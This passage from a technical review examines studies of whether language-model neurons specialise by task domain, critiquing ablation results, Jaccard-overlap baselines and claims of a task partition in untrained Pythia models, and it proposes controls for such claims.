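The overlaps depend on estimated scores, so Han and colleagues tested them by intervening on the neurons directly. For each pair of tasks, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task (the source) and ran the model on the original prompts of the other (the target). During these runs, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the target's alternative prompts.

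Suppose the source is subject–verb agreement and the target is determiner–noun agreement. The model reads a prompt that ends in "this", while the neurons selected for subject–verb agreement behave as if it ended in "these". If the target task relies on those neurons, the model becomes more likely to choose the plural noun. The researchers did this for all 2,070 combinations in which the source and target were different tasks.

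Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Formal reasoning accounts for much of the first figure, which would be about 19 points if each domain had equal weight. Within domains, the ablation results partly repeat the overlap results, because when two tasks share top neurons, ablating one task's neurons should also lower accuracy on the other. The ablation mainly confirms that the neurons affect the answers as the linear estimate predicts.

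The small effect across domains is harder to interpret, because this kind of ablation can miss neurons that the task depends on. If a neuron is equally active on both of the target's prompts, the replacement leaves its activation unchanged. Grammar neurons, for instance, might be essential for reading an arithmetic problem yet hardly react when 15 changes to 16.

Two other kinds of ablation largely answer this objection. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero or to their average activation, which removes their response to the prompt even if it is the same for both versions. Zeroing a language task's neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points on tasks from other domains. With average activations, the drops were 6.2 and 0.6 points. The neurons remain selective under all three methods, but these effects are much smaller than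 the 19.6 points the original method gave for language in this model. The original method replaces a neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas the other two only remove information.

Social reasoning gave the weakest result. Ablating a social task's neurons harmed other social tasks more than tasks from other domains, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.074). Ablating social neurons also harmed social tasks more than ablating other domains' neurons did, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.146). The difference in overlap was significant (p = 0.0165), as were the differences in Qwen2.5-32B when ablation replaced activations with zeros or averages. The models therefore probably use some of the same neurons for different social tasks, but the evidence that these neurons form a separate group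 is much weaker than for language or formal reasoning.

### How the cutoff changes the map

The 0.1% cutoff is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.05% to 5%. The last column of the table shows the Jaccard index expected for two random sets of the same size, calculated from the formula above with *s* equal to the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Two random sets |
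|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

At every cutoff, tasks in the same domain overlapped significantly more than tasks in different domains. The ratio was more than five at the 0.05% cutoff but only 1.4 at 5%.

Larger sets share more neurons by chance, but this explains only a small part of the decline at these cutoffs. If we subtract the expected overlap of random sets from the figures for 5%, we get 11.5% within domains and 7.6% across them, and the ratio is still only 1.5. The more likely explanation, which Han and colleagues favour, is that neurons lower in the ranking tend to be less specialised and contribute a little to many kinds of task.

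The ablations support this explanation. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons for a domain lowered performance by 15.0 points in that domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively. The domains are therefore well separated in the highest-scoring neurons, but much less so in the rest of the network.

Li and Li's top 983 neurons are 1% of the neurons in Pythia-410M, so the closest comparison in the large models is the row for 1%, where the ratio is 2.1. A cutoff of 0.1% would leave only 98 neurons per task in Pythia-410M. An overlap of *s* = 0.058, as in the example from Mistral-Small-24B, would then be about six neurons, and a change of one or two neurons would alter the overlap considerably.

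### Larger units and less separation

Other studies of finished models have found less separation than Han and colleagues did. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five formal tasks, which test the rules of language, with five functional tasks, which require reasoning, keeping track of a situation or recalling facts. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. For each task they looked for a circuit, which here means the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that retains at least 85% of the model's performance. They scored the connections with EAP-IG, a method they had developed earlier.

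The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly higher than for random circuits. But when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters did not follow the division between formal and functional.

Differences in circuit size make these figures harder to interpret. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the circuit for a task about the colours of objects contained 3.00%. For two circuits of these sizes, the highest possible Jaccard index is 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24. An index of 0.11 would mean that the larger circuit contained about half of the smaller one.

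Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, by running it on the second task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its values for the alternative prompt. By this measure, formal and functional tasks did separate, since circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind. Circuits that share few connections may therefore still be able to do similar things.

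Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines several kinds of thinking for which the brain has separate networks. This could explain the low overlap among functional tasks, since comparing dates and recalling capital cities may have little in common. It does not explain why the formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks. The choice of tasks may be part of the reason, since Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks differ quite a lot, while Han and colleagues' eight language tasks include several kinds of grammatical agreement.

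The size of the units is probably more important. If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP block, a map of neurons would show no overlap between them, but a map of blocks would show that they share the block.

Li and Subramani measured this effect by applying the same methods to components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and to neurons. Their models had 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons. For each of six tasks, they compared the damage from ablating the task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five. With components, the difference was 0.7 points when they selected circuits with EAP-IG and 5.4 points when they used relevance patching. With neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

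The overlaps agreed with the ablations. With EAP-IG, the component circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The neuron circuits barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. The ablation result did not hold for one task, in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. When Li and Subramani ablated that task's own neurons, the model's accuracy did not change.

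These results fit Han and colleagues' finding that the division is between neurons rather than larger components, but they support specialisation more than modularity. Five of the six tasks could each have had their own neurons without any grouping by domain, and the only clear sharing was between two nearly identical tests.

Features, the components that sparse autoencoders extract from activations, may be organised in a similar way. Li and Subramani found that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as task-specific as neuron circuits. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that internal features form groups with distinct functions, and that these groups are stable and partly the same across models.

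### Localisers from neuroscience

Researchers can also look for specialised units without minimal pairs. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the localisers that neuroscientists use to find specialised areas of the brain. A localiser compares activity during a task of interest with activity during a similar task that lacks the feature being studied. To find language units, the researchers gave the models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences.

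Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tests in all ten models where this was tried, and removing as few as 0.125% of the units had a clear effect. Ablating the same number of random units had little effect.

The results for reasoning were less consistent. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, then tested those units on mathematics questions. In only three of ten models, ablating these units harmed performance on difficult questions more than ablating random units. For social reasoning, they compared stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps, and found the expected effect in four of ten models.

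This method might miss a division that attribution patching can find. It selects units by their activation alone, so it can pick ones like neuron P in the earlier example, which reacted strongly to the prompts but hardly affected the answer. The units were also coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, and these coordinates need not line up with separate functions. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the tests used only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning and one cutoff, 1%. The inconsistent results are therefore weak evidence against separate neurons for reasoning in larger models.

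The positive result for language is also open to question. Hanna and colleagues point out that some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A comparison of activations is likely to select these units, and setting them to zero can disrupt almost anything the model does. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can no longer understand a question on any subject. By contrast, ablating Han and colleagues' language neurons had almost no effect on the other domains. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found units that the model needs for any text, while Han and colleagues may have found units that it needs for particular grammatical choices.

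### Skills without neurons of their own

Attempts to cut a model down to one skill are the most direct challenge to the idea that skills have separate neurons. If a skill's neurons were separate, one could delete the rest and keep the skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, using the prediction of Python code as the skill. They estimated how much each part of the model contributed to predicting Python, deleted the parts with the lowest scores, and trained the remaining network on Python files.

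After a moderate amount of this training, a model with its lowest-scoring parts removed did no better than one with random parts removed. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the relevant features did not seem to belong to a separate set of Python neurons, at least not one they could identify from their scores.

This result is compatible with Han and colleagues' map, because the two experiments measure different things. Predicting whole Python files involves names, comments, arithmetic and layout, while a minimal pair isolates a single choice. Pruning also keeps a large part of the network. In Michaud and colleagues' other pruning runs on this model, 20% to 70% of the neurons remained, and Han and colleagues' results for wide cutoffs suggest that sets of this size would be far less specialised than the top 0.1%. The extra training may also have let the remaining neurons compensate for the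 deleted ones. Still, the experiment shows that the neurons with high scores for a skill are not the only ones it needs.

Michaud and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with two unrelated families of subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd or even. They then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the first family's hardest subtask recoverable with a little training. The remaining network could often still do the corresponding subtask from the second family to some extent, so the two families had not been using fully separate neurons.

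The two families were much more entangled with some random seeds than with others, and in some networks the deletion did remove the second family's skill. Further training with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights separated the families much more cleanly. Ordinary training can therefore solve two unrelated problems with or without a clean division, at least in small networks. Han and colleagues' results were similar across six models, but they cover only one training run of each, so they cannot show how much the division varies between seeds.

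### Similar prompts as an alternative explanation

Tasks in the same domain have similar subjects and vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. To test whether this similarity could explain the map, Han and colleagues replaced the neuron overlaps with four measures of how similar the tasks' prompts were and grouped the tasks again.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
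|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of sentences | 0.39 |
| GloVe, word vectors based on which words occur together | 0.36 |
| TF-IDF, word counts that give more weight to rare words | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors for tokens | 0.04 |

None of the four measures of prompt similarity recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. Han and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, and belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap with all four measures (p < 0.001). The coefficient for sharing a domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT, which compares the meaning of whole sentences. So similarity in meaning seems to explain a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

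These controls compare whole prompts, but attribution scores depend on the difference between two prompts and on the possible answers. Two tasks can have sentences about unrelated subjects but use the same replacement, such as "these" for "this". As in the ten-neuron example, an identical replacement can produce a high overlap even in a random network. A stricter control would measure how similar the two tasks' replacements and answers are.

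Han and colleagues' other control was GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which they ran on all 46 tasks, whether or not it could solve them. GPT-2 got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three figures are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions.

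Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks in different domains (p = 0.0003). Most of this effect came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), whereas leaving out any other domain did not weaken the effect. Han and colleagues conclude that the grouping depends on the ability to do the tasks. The difference between same-domain and different-domain pairs was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models. Han and colleagues overstate this contrast when they describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any of the large models, because it was a little over half as large as the smallest effect among them.

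The GPT-2 result is evidence that the prompts alone do not make every network separate the three kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size, training text and instruction tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ability.

GPT-2 also cannot stand in for an untrained network, because training on a large amount of text has taught it grammar and a good deal about the meanings of words. The grouping of its language tasks could come from this learning or from the design of the tasks, since three of the eight replace one determiner with another. An untrained network has learned nothing, but the tasks would still overlap in this way. The lack of clear grouping among GPT-2's reasoning tasks does not show that an untrained network would lack it too, because training could have weakened a pattern that was there at the start.

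A suitable control would run the same prompts and scoring through the six large architectures with random weights. It would also need tasks that the networks cannot solve, as in the GPT-2 analysis, and a baseline suited to random networks. Han and colleagues report no such control, so their map cannot show how much of the 12.9% overlap within domains existed before training.

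## Reading the map in an untrained network

Li and Li did measure neuron overlap at step 0, though in a much smaller model, Pythia-410M. Their 14 tasks follow those of Han and colleagues. Eight are language tasks, four are physical (temperature, solubility, elasticity and buoyancy), and two are about what other people think. Each top-neuron set contains 983 neurons. Overlaps in this section are fractions of set size unless labelled as Jaccard indices.

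Of the three determiner–noun tasks, the regular task uses nouns such as "boy" and "boys", the irregular task uses nouns such as "axis" and "axes", and the adjective task puts an adjective between the determiner and the noun, as in "this bad dish".

The study is an unreviewed preprint about one small model. Li and Li trained the model twice, with 16-bit numbers in the first run and 32-bit numbers in the second, but could not confirm whether the runs also differed in seed, learning-rate schedule or batches. They report in the appendix that two audit files cited in the project's internal reports are missing. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent with each other.

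Checking the results for step 0 doesn't require training a model, because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published the starting weights of every Pythia model. Li and Li estimate that scoring 14 tasks at step 0 takes less than a minute, even in a model nearly seven times as large.

### Overlap before the first update

| Pair of tasks | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular | 0.153 (about 150 neurons) | 0.140 (138 neurons) |
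| Adjective with regular or irregular | 0.028 to 0.029 (about 28 neurons) | 0.0422 on average (41.5 neurons) |

Li and Li conclude that the regular–irregular pair already overlaps at 3.6 times the baseline before training. They get 3.6 by dividing the pair's overlap, 0.153, by 0.0422, a baseline they call the substrate and describe as independent of the task. But 0.0422 is the average overlap at step 1 of the two pairs that include the adjective task. The ratio therefore compares one pair of grammar tasks with two others, and it doesn't show how much unrelated tasks would overlap.

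The baseline also comes from a different step. Dividing by the adjective pairs' overlap at step 0 gives a ratio of 5.4 rather than 3.6. Learning is unlikely to explain why the overlaps changed between the two steps. The learning rate started at 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the first update of the AdamW training algorithm changes each weight by roughly that amount. Typical starting weights in Pythia are more than a thousand times larger.

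A more likely reason is that the two measurements were made differently. According to the appendix, even and odd steps of the second run used different "attribution slots", which created an artificial two-step cycle in the results. The paper does not define these slots. If step 0 followed the same alternation, the 3.6-fold figure is a ratio of two different kinds of measurement.

The results were similar across random seeds. At step 1, the coefficient of variation of the regular–irregular overlap (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 0.036, or about five neurons in 138. Li and Li do not say how many seeds they used for this figure. For the adjective pairs, they used two seeds and found overlaps between 0.024 and 0.038. The two training runs also agreed closely at step 1 (0.140 and 0.142), but this may not be further evidence of consistency, because the runs might have started from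 the same weights.

In a table of rejected hypotheses, Li and Li give the overlap of the adjective pairs as about 0.145, which is five times the low figure in the main text and hard to reconcile with it. The table may refer to artificial prompts, but Li and Li do not say so.

The evidence for a partition at step 0 also covers few tasks. Fourteen tasks form 91 pairs, and Li and Li report step-0 overlaps for three of those pairs, all from the same grammatical construction. In their appendix, the top neurons for grammar and physics start with a Jaccard index of 0.06. The overlap of about 0.028 between the regular and adjective determiner tasks corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.014. If these figures are comparable, which the appendix does not make clear, grammar initially shared more neurons with physics than the two determiner tasks shared with each other, which is the opposite of what a map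 organised by domain would show.

### Why a whole layer can score zero

For both the regular and irregular tasks, 39% to 45% of the top neurons were in layer 0, the first layer. An even spread across the 24 layers would put about 4% there. The share stayed in this range when Li and Li replaced the prompts with artificial templates, used symbols as answers or filled the sentences with random strings. They regard the share as a constant of the architecture and the scoring method, but have no explanation for its size.

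In the adjective task, by contrast, every neuron in layer 0 scored exactly zero. The paper reports this for "all 98,304 neurons", but that is the number in the whole network, and layer 0 has only 4,096. Li and Li do not identify the cause, but the last-position rule offers the simple explanation given earlier. Both prompts of a pair end in the same word, such as "bad", and a neuron in layer 0 receives only that word.

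Biderman and colleagues confirm that attention and the MLP work in parallel in Pythia. The model also uses rotary position embeddings, which affect only the calculation inside attention and add nothing to the token's vector. The activation of a neuron in layer 0 is therefore

z = σ(w · N(x) + b)

where *x* is the vector of the token at that position, N is a normalisation step, and *w* and *b* are the neuron's input weights and constant. Nothing in the formula depends on earlier words, so in the adjective task zₒ and zₐ are identical and the score is zero, however large the gradient is. Attention can carry information about the determiner to the last position, but it reaches the MLPs only from layer 1 onwards.

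This is an inference from the architecture, and Li and Li do not report testing it. It also leads to predictions about the other tasks. The table uses Han and colleagues' example prompts with the answer removed.

| Task | End of one prompt | End of the other | Prediction for layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | "disgusts that" | "disgusts those" | Nonzero scores possible |
| Irregular nouns | "noticed that" | "noticed those" | Nonzero scores possible |
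| Subject–verb agreement | "The actresses" | "The actress" | Nonzero scores possible |
| Noun after an adjective | "this bad" | "these bad" | All zero |
| Gender of pronouns | "Katherine can't help" | "Thomas can't help" | All zero |
| "Any" or "some" | "have broken" | "have broken" | All zero |
| Category names | "and other" | "and other" | All zero |
| Plurals of invented words | Start of an invented word | Same start | All zero |
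| Physical reasoning | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | All zero |

If the two social tasks also end in the same token, 11 of the 14 tasks should have no top neurons in layer 0. Li and Li report layer-0 shares only for the three determiner tasks, but this prediction could be checked against their saved scores.

The explanation also predicts that the zeros will last, because training can change *w* and *b* but cannot give a layer-0 neuron access to earlier words. The adjective task's layer-0 scores were still exactly zero at the end of Li and Li's run. If learning had moved the task out of layer 0, we would expect small scores rather than exact zeros. In a transformer whose MLP comes after attention, such as GPT-2, the layer-0 scores should be nonzero even before training.

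Li and Li also found no adjective-task neurons in layer 0 with a second measure, which multiplies a gradient by a quantity *a* that the paper does not define. This result fits the explanation if *a* is the difference between the two activations, but it would be surprising if *a* is the activation itself, since neurons in layer 0 are active on both prompts.

### Changing the prompts

Li and Li tried several changes to the prompts, which partially test the explanation. With a "mismatch" version of the adjective task, layer 0's share of the top neurons rose from zero to 0.405, about the same as in the other two tasks, so something about the original prompts must have caused the zeros. We would expect this result if the mismatched prompts ended in different words, as their name suggests.

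Another experiment seems to contradict the explanation. Li and Li inserted either a random word or a punctuation mark between the determiner and the noun, so that the determiner was no longer the last word of the prompt. If they inserted the same token in both prompts of a pair, all the scores in layer 0 should have dropped to zero. But the number of top neurons there fell only from 428 to 409 with one kind of insertion and to 410 with the other.

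The two can be reconciled if the inserted tokens differed within each pair. This could easily happen with random words if the software chose one separately for each prompt. It is less natural for punctuation, although the software might have chosen randomly between, say, a comma and a dash. The experiment might also have scored the neurons at the determiner instead of the last position. The paper does not give enough detail to decide, and Li and Li list the contrast between the adjective and the random word as an open problem.

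Comparing the last tokens of each pair of prompts would settle whether the explanation is right. If the inserted tokens are identical and the scores come from the last position, the explanation is wrong for this model as it was run. Checking which neurons ranked highest would also help, because a similar count does not show that the same neurons remained. Different random words in the two prompts would cause activation differences unrelated to the determiners, so the 409 neurons should be mostly different from the original 428.

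### How much overlap to expect by chance

If the adjective task has no top neurons in layer 0, it cannot share any there with another task. The regular and irregular tasks each have about 400 top neurons among the layer's 4,096, so they would share some even if those neurons were chosen at random within the layer. A fair baseline has to account for how many top neurons each task has in each layer.

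Suppose two tasks have aₗ and bₗ top neurons in layer *l*, and that each set is a random choice within the layer. The expected overlap is

(1/983) × Σ aₗbₗ / 4,096

where the sum runs over all 24 layers. If both sets are spread evenly over the network, they share about 10 neurons, which gives an overlap of 0.01.

Suppose 40% of each of the regular and irregular sets is in layer 0 and the rest is spread evenly over the other 23 layers. Each task then has 393 neurons in layer 0 and 590 elsewhere. By chance, the two sets would share about 38 neurons in layer 0 (393²/4,096) and about 4 in the later layers. The expected overlap is 0.042.

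Layer 0 contributes nothing to the overlap between the regular and adjective sets, because all 983 adjective neurons are in the later layers. Those layers have 94,208 neurons, including 590 from the regular set, so the two sets would share about 6 neurons by chance, an expected overlap of 0.006. The regular–irregular pair therefore shares 3.6 times as many neurons as expected by chance, and the adjective pairs share 4.6 times as many.

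The first baseline equals Li and Li's substrate of 0.0422 by coincidence. Their figure comes from pairs with the adjective task, for which the chance level is only 0.006.

At step 0, the regular–irregular overlap is 5.4 times as high as the adjective overlap, but chance alone would make it nearly seven times as high. The missing neurons in layer 0 are therefore enough to explain why the adjective task looks separate.

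The later neurons are probably not spread evenly, though. An even spread would give the regular and irregular sets an average layer of about 7, but Li and Li report averages between 0.5 and 1.2 during training, and about 2 for some artificial versions of the task. The adjective set had an average layer of 7.9 at first, whereas an even spread over layers 1 to 23 would give 12. Concentrating the sets in fewer layers raises their expected overlap.

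| Assumed position of the top neurons | Regular–irregular, expected | Observed ÷ expected | Adjective pairs, expected | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 24 layers, for every task | 0.010 | 15 | 0.010 | 2.9 |
| Regular and irregular: 40% in layer 0, the rest even over layers 1–23. Adjective: even over layers 1–23 | 0.042 | 3.6 | 0.006 | 4.6 |
| Regular and irregular: 40% in layer 0, the rest even over layers 1–3. Adjective: even over layers 1–15 | 0.067 | 2.3 | 0.010 | 3.0 |
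| Regular and irregular: as in the row above. Adjective: half in layers 1–3, half even over layers 5–23 | 0.067 | 2.3 | 0.024 | 1.2 |

The last two rows give average layers close to those reported, 1.2 for the regular and irregular sets and 8 for the adjective set. In the last row, the adjective pairs overlap only slightly more than expected by chance. We cannot determine from the published averages which row is closest to the truth, because many different distributions have the same average. Knowing the number of top neurons in each layer would be enough to calculate the right baseline.

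The neurons' uneven spread across layers cannot explain all of the regular–irregular overlap. Even if both tasks' neurons outside layer 0 were all in one layer, the tasks would share only about 85 of them by chance. Adding the 38 shared neurons in layer 0 gives an overlap of 0.125, still below the observed 0.153.

### Shared words before shared grammar

This is probably because both tasks replace the same determiners. Each neuron in layer 0 then has the same activation difference in both tasks, whatever the rest of the sentence, as in the ten-neuron example.

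The second factor in the score, the gradient, is hardly shared between the tasks because it depends on the possible answers, which differ. An untrained network assigns each token a separate random output vector, so the direction that favours "boy" over "boys" is unrelated to the direction that favours "axis" over "axes". Pythia also draws its output vectors separately from its input vectors, so the answers' output vectors don't resemble the determiners' input vectors either. Each neuron's total is therefore roughly a shared activation difference multiplied by a task-specific gradient sum.

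To estimate how much overlap this produces, we assume that the activation differences and gradient sums follow normal distributions, that the gradient sums of the two tasks are independent, and that we select the top 393 neurons in layer 0 for each task. The two sets then share about 81 neurons, compared with 38 for independent choices. The overlap falls to about 67 if half of the pairs replace "this" with "these" and the other half replace "that" with "those", because a neuron's activation differences for the two replacements are unrelated.

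The same effect should occur in layers 1 to 3 while activations there still mainly reflect the last token. If it doubles or triples the 28 neurons expected by chance in those layers (third row of the table), the two tasks would share between 120 and 170 neurons in total, a range that includes the observed 150. By this rough estimate, repeated words could produce the whole overlap even if nothing in the network is specific to grammatical agreement.

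An experiment by Li and Li supports the idea that the gradients are specific to the answers. When they changed the answer in artificial prompts, about 85% of a task's top neurons changed. The roughly 15% that stayed the same is close to the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks, which also have different answers. Li and Li warn that figures from artificial prompts do not carry over exactly to the real tasks, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

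Research on image classifiers has found a similar effect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter for a network's decision. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and checked whether the highlighted areas changed. Some methods that multiply the input by the gradient still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The outline came from the input, which can remain visible even when multiplied by a random gradient.

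Attribution patching is also a product of this kind, with the activation difference in place of the input. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the ranking by absolute value stayed similar to the original, while the correlation between signed rankings dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Li and Li use signed scores, but their top sets can still overlap more than chance would predict. In the estimate above, the two tasks' signed scores are uncorrelated, yet their top sets share about twice as many neurons as independent sets would. This is because a neuron with a large activation difference is more likely to have an extreme score on either task, and half the time that score is positive.

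Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a result that does not depend on learned weights may still reveal something about the architecture. Such a result is therefore legitimate evidence about what exists before training. The step-0 overlap reflects how the architecture and the prompts combine, but it may come from the words in the prompts rather than the tasks.

### Features that exist at initialisation

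Other studies of untrained language models have also found mainly traces of individual words. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, examined 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, including step 0. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that breaks the activations of all the checkpoints together into features. Each feature has a separate output vector for every checkpoint, and its length indicates how strong the feature is at that point in training.

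Ge and colleagues found a group of features that already responded to specific tokens at step 0. These features weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually declined, while most other features began to form only around step 1,000. The activations came from the middle of each network (layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B). Information about the current token can therefore survive many layers of random weights, so shared determiners could plausibly cause overlap beyond layer 0.

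Heap and colleagues also found token-specific features in random networks using autoencoders, and measured how these features change with depth. In trained networks, features in later layers were spread over a wider range of tokens, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, the features did not become more complex with depth. Heap and colleagues could not tell whether random networks merely preserve the structure of their inputs or add to it. In small artificial tests, they found some evidence for both. The outputs of a random MLP were fairly sparse even when its inputs were unstructured noise.

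These studies describe patterns in the activations. They do not measure which neurons affect an answer or how many neurons two tasks share, but their findings are consistent with the explanation above. If activations in an untrained network mainly reflect which words are present, two tasks should share neurons when they replace the same words, whether or not they require the same kind of thinking.

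### Controls for a claim about step 0

To show that a task partition exists at initialisation, researchers would need to separate the effect of the task from the effects of its words and its layers. They would first need a baseline from the same training step, measurement method and pair of tasks. They could get one by repeatedly choosing random neurons in each layer to stand in for the top neurons, keeping the number per layer fixed. This gives the overlap expected by chance, and how much it varies, without assuming how the top neurons are spread across layers.

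The same prompts can then be rearranged into new comparisons. The table below gives the result expected for each comparison if repeated words and layer positions explain everything.

| Comparison in an untrained network | Expected overlap if only words and layers matter |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the regular task, with the same determiners but different nouns | About the same as the regular–irregular overlap |
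| Regular pairs with "this" and "these" against regular pairs with "that" and "those", with different nouns | About the baseline, despite the shared grammatical rule |
| The regular task against prompts with the same determiners but meaningless answers, such as "green" and "seven" | About the same as the regular–irregular overlap |
| The regular and irregular tasks, with new random token vectors for each minimal pair | About the baseline |

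The first two comparisons are the most informative. If two halves of the regular task overlap no more than the regular task overlaps with the irregular one, the top-neuron set of an untrained network is not a stable property of the task. If "this" and "these" use different neurons from "that" and "those", the network has no neurons for agreement in general. In the second comparison, an overlap clearly above the baseline would be much better evidence for a partition than any published figure.

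The last comparison adapts the control in which Heap and colleagues gave tokens inconsistent vectors. Within a minimal pair, the tokens shared by both prompts should keep the same vectors, since otherwise the prompts would differ everywhere. Each new pair should get new vectors. Words then have no consistent vectors across pairs, but the sentences keep their structure.

Scoring neurons only at the last position also needs a control. Adding up the scores over all positions would include neurons that react at the determiner, so the adjective task should regain top neurons in layer 0. If its overlap with the regular task then rises to about the level of the regular–irregular pair, the separation came from measuring only at the last position. Running the tasks through an untrained model with attention before the MLP would also test this explanation.

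The choice of random weights for the control also matters. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's actual starting weights with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. On several measures, the network with matched weights was closer to the trained model. They suggest this may be due to the scale of the weights, which changes during training. Overlap at step 0 might also depend on the scale of the starting weights, so a researcher who compares trained and untrained maps should include both kinds of random network.

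A claim about a map needs the check against exact patching described earlier, results for all 91 pairs of tasks from many random seeds, and a permutation test of the domain labels like the one Han and colleagues used. The physical tasks are a particularly good test because their prompts end in the same way and, if the explanation above is right, cannot share neurons in layer 0. The available figures suggest that these tasks would not stand out as a group. Li and Li found that, for nearly all of the first 85 training steps, physical tasks overlapped with each other about as much as with tasks from other domains, with a typical ratio of 1.02.

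## Following the map through the first training steps

The evidence from step 0 shows no partition by domain, but one could still form soon after training starts. Li and Li scored every neuron after each update, so they could look for changes that take only a step or two. They found that the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks rose from 0.14 at step 1 to 0.54 at step 85, with a little over half of the increase coming in two sudden jumps.

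### Gaps between public checkpoints

The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show these jumps. In Li and Li's second run, the jumps came between steps 18 and 19 and between steps 79 and 80. The early Pythia checkpoints are at powers of two, so there are none between steps 16 and 32 or between steps 64 and 128.

Most other public models have even fewer early checkpoints. The first version of Pythia had none between steps 0 and 1,000, and Biderman and colleagues added the early ones when they retrained the models in 2023. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Olmo 3 has none in this range, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) uses 222 checkpoints per run, but the first one after step 0 is at step 101.

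The whole process can happen before the first available checkpoint. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, comes after 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 of Li and Li's steps. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that OLMoE's neurons were already clearly specialised by domain at that point.

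The public checkpoints could still confirm part of Li and Li's result. Scoring Pythia-410M at steps 16, 32, 64 and 128 in all ten seeds would show whether the overlap usually rises in these two intervals, but not whether the rise is sudden.

### What a model has learned by step 80

At 2²¹ tokens per step, the model has trained on about 40 million tokens by step 19 and 168 million by step 80, which is less than 0.06% of a full Pythia run.

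*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) of the public Pythia-160M, a smaller model of the same design. The last column converts each loss to the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

| Step | Tokens read | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 million | 11.04 | 62,500 |
| 16 | 34 million | 10.47 | 35,400 |
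| 32 | 67 million | 9.99 | 21,900 |
| 64 | 134 million | 9.32 | 11,200 |
| 128 | 268 million | 8.19 | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 5.43 | 229 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 4.71 | 111 |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so at step 16 the Pythia model does only slightly better than chance. Li and Li's model is larger and may have had a different learning-rate schedule, so its loss at a given step could be somewhat lower or higher.

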